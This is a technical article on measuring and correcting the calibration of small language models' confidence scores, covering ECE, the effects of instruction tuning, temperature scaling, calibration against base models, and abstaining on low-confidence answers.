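|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.939 | 55.1 |
| 2nd | 1.000 | 64.5 |
| 3rd | 1.000 | 72.8 |
| 4th | 1.000 | 79.5 |
| 5th | 1.000 | 88.1 |
| 6th | 1.000 | 92.1 |
| 7th | 1.000 | 96.3 |
| 8th | 1.000 | 97.6 |
| 9th | 1.000 | 99.1 |
| 10th | 1.000 | 99.7 |

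In nine of the ten groups, the mean confidence rounds to 1.000, yet accuracy rises from 64.5% to 99.7% across them. The model's confidences are useless as percentages, but they tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which is why the AUROC is 0.82. Rounding them to three decimal places would remove most of that ordering.

When a model's confidence is concentrated near 1, most of the chance inflation that makes ECE unreliable in small samples also disappears. A group's accuracy can then hardly exceed its confidence, so chance variation can lower ECE as well as raise it. On 300 BoolQ questions, Qwen3 4B's ECE would average about 15 points with a standard error of about 2, the same as for its accuracy.

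### Letter probabilities on science and mathematics questions

The idea that instruction tuning harms calibration goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which, as Müller and colleagues note, showed a higher ECE after instruction tuning. A year later, Ye and colleagues measured uncertainty by the size of prediction sets, which contain every answer option above a probability cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the set would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Instruction tuning tended to make these sets larger, which they interpreted as greater uncertainty. Larger sets are also compatible with overconfidence. When a model is almost certain of a wrong answer, it gives the right one a tiny probability, so the cut-off must be very low to include it, which lets in other wrong options too.

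Müller and colleagues compared the letter probabilities of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on 25,316 questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GPQA and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In most model families, the instruction-tuned version put nearly all the probability on one letter. Mistral's models were the main exception. They were also the only small models in the study (Ministral 8B and the two versions of Mistral Nemo 12B), so its evidence for this concentration comes entirely from larger models. The BoolQ results show that it also happens in Qwen3 4B.

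Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave the final letter a probability close to 1. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models compared several options at length and gave more moderate probabilities, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better. All of these models have at least 20 billion parameters. It is not known whether Qwen3 4B or 8B behaves like the larger Qwen3 models in thinking mode.

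### A study in which instruction tuning sometimes helped

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The task was to assign a short request to a voice assistant, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", to one of 60 categories. They measured calibration on the first 500 examples of a dataset called MASSIVE. Eight base models had an instruction-tuned partner:

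| Model | ECE, base (points) | ECE, instruction-tuned (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.4 | 12.4 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.8 | 20.7 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0 | 8.5 | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 6.6 | −10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.7 | 17.9 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.0 | 44.8 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6 | 32.9 | −6.7 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 17.1 | 24.9 | +7.8 |

Calibration got worse in five pairs and better in three, with the ECE falling by about three fifths in Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. With 500 examples, chance alone typically moves the difference between two such ECEs by 2 or 3 points. That could explain the change in Llama 3.2 1B and perhaps Qwen2.5 0.5B, but not changes of more than 10 points, such as those in Qwen2.5 3B and 7B.

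The way the study measured confidence is a more likely explanation. The models wrote their answers freely, and the study multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. A category name of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, gets a confidence of only 0.49, which can make a model look underconfident. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 31.2% and an ECE of 39.6 points. Overconfidence alone can't push the ECE above the error rate, because confidence can't exceed 1, so the model must have been underconfident on many answers. If instruction tuning makes such a model more certain of its wording, the higher confidence can lower its ECE, though it would raise the ECE of a well-calibrated model.

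A low ECE did not mean that a model was good in this test. Pythia 1.4B, an older base model, had the lowest ECE, 3.2 points, but it got 3% of the examples right and gave its answers very low probabilities.

The task matters too, since choosing among 60 categories leaves more room for doubt than choosing among four letters. How each developer trained its models also matters. Outsiders can't fully reconstruct how official instruction-tuned models differ from their base models, and Mistral 7B got worse here although Mistral's models were the exception in the letter-probability study.

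Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid that last problem with a controlled experiment in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They trained each of three base models on known collections of requests and replies, then tested the models on two translated benchmarks whose questions come without passages. GlobalMMLU has about 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX has about 12,000 in each of 29, so the averages below have almost no sampling error.

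| Model | Test | ECE, base (points) | After OpenHermes data | After Tulu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 5.1 | 31.7 | 18.5 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 2.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 4.0 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 15.0 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE in ten of the twelve cases, by 1 to 27 points. Mistral 7B's calibration improved slightly on MMLU-ProX with both collections. In Yoruba, which the training data didn't include, the tuned models became more confident without becoming more accurate. Instruction tuning harms calibration more often than it helps when confidence comes from the answer options, but the effect varies so much in size that a tester has to measure it for each model.

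### How training could cause overconfidence

Base models learn from a loss that favours honest probabilities. Suppose that in 100 similar contexts the next token is B in 80 cases and C in 20. If the model gives B a probability of q and C the rest, its average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 0.8. Any other value costs the model something, so training pushes its probabilities towards the real frequencies.

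Reward-based training works differently. If the model chooses B with probability q and earns 1 for each correct answer, its expected reward is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This keeps rising until q is 1, so the best policy is always to answer B, even though B is right only 80% of the time. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, has a similar tendency, because its loss keeps falling as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, however often each answer is actually right.

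Comparisons of successive training stages support this account. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The ECE was 14.9 points after supervised fine-tuning (training on written replies) and rose to 25.1 after DPO. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers left it at 25.2, perhaps because there was little uncertainty left to remove. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers and found that the DPO version of Mistral 7B was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated.

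Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same seven tasks, including BoolQ. Supervised fine-tuning cut the BoolQ ECE from 14.9 points to 1.3, which shows that it can repair overconfidence on the tasks it covers. Reward-based training left the ECE at 12.0 and DPO left it at 10.5. Both lowered it by making the model more accurate, and the ECE still almost equalled the error rate. The experiment can't show what caused the overconfidence, because Qwen3 had already been through reward-based training and neither more of that training nor DPO raised its ECE further.

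Supervised training can also harm calibration. It was the only kind Huang and colleagues used, and it usually made calibration worse. The training data probably explain why Xie's team got different results. They used thousands of questions from the tested datasets, so the model could learn how often it was right on them. Training on general requests and replies doesn't teach it this. Huang's team suggest another cause, that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, but they didn't test this.

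They also tested a remedy called label smoothing. The developer sets the target probability for the next token in the reply slightly below the usual 1 and spreads the remainder over all the other tokens. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the ECE of Gemma 2 2B on GlobalMMLU after training on OpenHermes was 4.4 points instead of 31.7, and that of Llama 3.1 8B was 3.2 instead of 7.1. Accuracy barely changed. Label smoothing has to be applied during training, so someone who downloads a finished model needs a correction that works afterwards.

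### Agreement among repeated answers

Confidence can also be measured by how often several reasoned answers agree, instead of by letter probabilities. Müller and colleagues compared this agreement with stated percentages and P(True), using only 250 questions from each dataset. Of the 12 models they tested, the only small ones were again Mistral Nemo and Ministral 8B. Stated percentages and P(True) were mostly high whether or not the answer was right, while agreement matched accuracy much better.

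The models judged each multiple-choice option separately, and three quarters of the options are incorrect, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. Good calibration on these verdicts therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the final choice. One of the main comparisons also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups, which can be perfect even if every confidence is 20 points too high.

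*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports a less favourable result, that instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Its more than 650 evaluations tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, some with only half a billion parameters, on mathematics problems or factual questions with open answers. A model's confidence on a question was the share of its 50 replies that fell in the largest group with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

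According to the paper, a base model stays calibrated if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, lowering those confidences would reduce its training loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. A model that needs to reason can't predict its answer in advance. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in a much smaller share of replies.

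The two studies differ in their questions, their models and what counts as agreement, so they don't settle whether agreement would work for a small instruction-tuned model reading a passage. Agreement can't help much when the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, because it only estimates the probability the model gives that letter.

### Temperature scaling

The easiest common correction is to replace the usual temperature of 1 with another fixed value, τ. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers option B's probability from 0.83 to 0.58. The tester chooses the τ that gives the smallest average of −ln p on held-out questions with known answers, where p is the probability of the correct option. This average heavily penalises confident mistakes: a correct option with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the sum, while one with a probability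 of 0.8 adds 0.2.

Consider an invented model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with a score gap of 6 between its two options. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 0.998, but it is right only 80% of the time. The average loss is smallest when the corrected confidence is 0.80, which requires

6/τ = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

and so a temperature of 4.3.

If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the accuracy measured on 100 held-out questions has a standard error of 4 points. The fitted temperature is 5.2 if the sample contains 76 right answers and 3.6 if it contains 84, and its 95% range is about 3.0 to 6.3. For a model this overconfident, even an imprecise temperature is far better than none. The corrected confidence will on average be about 3 points from the true accuracy, compared with 20 points before the correction.

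The tester needs to judge the result on questions that were not used for fitting. With 300 questions, the tester could fit on 100 and test on the other 200. A less wasteful method is to divide the 300 into five parts, fit the temperature on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat so that each part is tested once. Questions about the same passage should stay in the same part.

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number, so the highest score stays highest and the answers and accuracy don't change. The order of the confidences also stays the same with two options, and changes only a little with four. Temperature scaling therefore can't make the confidences much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A single temperature also can't fix errors that vary in direction. Invented model A was overconfident at 0.95 but underconfident at 0.50, so a temperature that lowers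 both confidences would improve calibration at 0.95 and worsen it at 0.50.

Qwen3 4B's accuracy on BoolQ rose steadily through nine groups whose confidences all rounded to 1.000. This contradicts, for at least one small model, Müller and colleagues' argument that temperature scaling is useless once the probabilities have collapsed onto one option because the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise. A tester can check whether those differences are informative by computing the AUROC from unrounded scores. If it is close to 0.5, temperature scaling can still match average confidence to accuracy, but it can't help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

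Some software makes this harder. Xie's team retrieved only the 20 most probable tokens and assigned all others a probability of zero. If the rejected option isn't among those 20, the chosen one gets a confidence of exactly 1, and no temperature can change it. People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid this problem by saving the raw scores of all the options.

### Corrections that need no answer key

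A law firm may have thousands of questions about its contracts but checked answers to only a few. For such cases, Luo and colleagues propose calibrating the instruction-tuned model against its base model, since base models tend to be better calibrated. Their program runs both models on the unanswered questions and chooses the temperature that brings the instruction-tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

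The simplest form of this makes the tuned model underconfident. When the two models choose different answers, the base model's probability describes its own choice, and the tuned model is usually more accurate. If the tuned model chooses B and the base model gives B only 0.1, the program raises the temperature to lower the tuned model's probability for B. With two options, fitting to such a question alone would raise the temperature without limit. The paper states that the same is true for any number of options, but the claim can fail with four, for instance when the base model favours an option that the tuned model ranked a close second. In the paper's example, the temperature fitted on disagreements kept climbing.

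The solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where both models give the same answer. The next table compares the resulting ECEs, in points, with those from averaging the probabilities over several orders of the options and from ordinary temperature scaling with an answer key. The Llama model is the version trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Model and test | No correction | Reordered options | Matched to base model | Temperature from answer key |
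|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 16.4 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 23.7 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 25.1 | 15.6 | 5.4 | not given |

The method without an answer key probably matches or beats the one that has it because there was little labelled data. On MMLU the study fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, with an average of about 27 labelled questions per subject. One temperature fitted on all subjects together would have been much steadier. The remaining ECEs of 8 or 9 points also overstate the true errors, because each is an average over subjects with about 250 test questions, where even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several points.

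Matching the base model works only as well as the base model is calibrated. The researchers also corrected GPT-4o, whose base model isn't public, using each of three small base models. The best calibrated, Gemma 3 12B, lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2 points to 7.0, and the worst calibrated, Llama 3 8B, lowered it to 8.0. A tester needs a prompt that makes the base model put most of its probability on valid answer letters, or there will be little to match. The tester also needs some checked answers to tell whether the correction has worked, though 100 would be enough to reveal a gap of 15 or 20 points.

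### Abstaining on the least confident fifth

A user who can't trust the percentages may still be able to use the order. The program ranks the answers by confidence, returns the top four fifths, and sends the rest to a person. The ten groups that Xie and colleagues report for Qwen3 4B are enough to calculate what this would achieve:

| Questions | Accuracy on all answers (%) | Accuracy without the least confident fifth (%) | Share of all errors in that fifth (%) |
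|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, model as downloaded | 84.4 | 90.6 | 52 |
| TriviaQA with documents, model as downloaded | 72.7 | 84.2 | 54 |
| BoolQ, after supervised fine-tuning | 89.3 | 95.0 | 62 |
| TriviaQA with documents, after supervised fine-tuning | 72.2 | 87.1 | 63 |

Checking the least confident fifth of the answers finds more than half of the errors, even in the downloaded model, whose confidences are badly miscalibrated. Checking a random fifth would find about 20%. If a person corrected every mistake in the least confident fifth of the BoolQ answers, overall accuracy would rise from 84.4% to 92.5%. Invented model A, whose AUROC is only 0.68, would gain less, going from 80% to about 84% accuracy on the answers it kept.

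A few hundred questions are enough to measure a gain of this size. With 300 BoolQ questions, the program would keep 240 answers and set aside 60, and the 6.2-point gain would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

The cut-off should be set as a share of the answers rather than a round number such as 0.9. On BoolQ, a cut-off of 0.9 would set aside less than a tenth of Qwen3 4B's answers, because even its second-lowest group has a mean confidence that rounds to 1.000. Xie's team had the same problem when they used confidence to decide which TriviaQA questions needed documents. Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions flagged from only 25.0% to 30.6%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 1.6% to 83.5%, so the user could choose how cautious to be.

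Calibration makes a fixed confidence cut-off meaningful, but it doesn't improve the ranking of answers much. Luo's team found that answers above every cut-off they tried were more accurate after their correction than before. Much of that improvement must come from keeping fewer answers, since lowering inflated confidences leaves fewer above the cut-off. Two methods are easier to compare if they set aside the same share of answers.

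A confidence cut-off chosen on one set of questions may also set aside a different share of another set. Suppose the law firm picks a cut-off that sets aside a fifth of its 300 test questions, then starts asking about longer contracts. The model's confidence may fall below the cut-off more often, or it may stay just as high while more of the answers are wrong. The firm would notice the first change because its staff would have more answers to check, but it would notice the second only if staff also kept checking a few of the confident answers.
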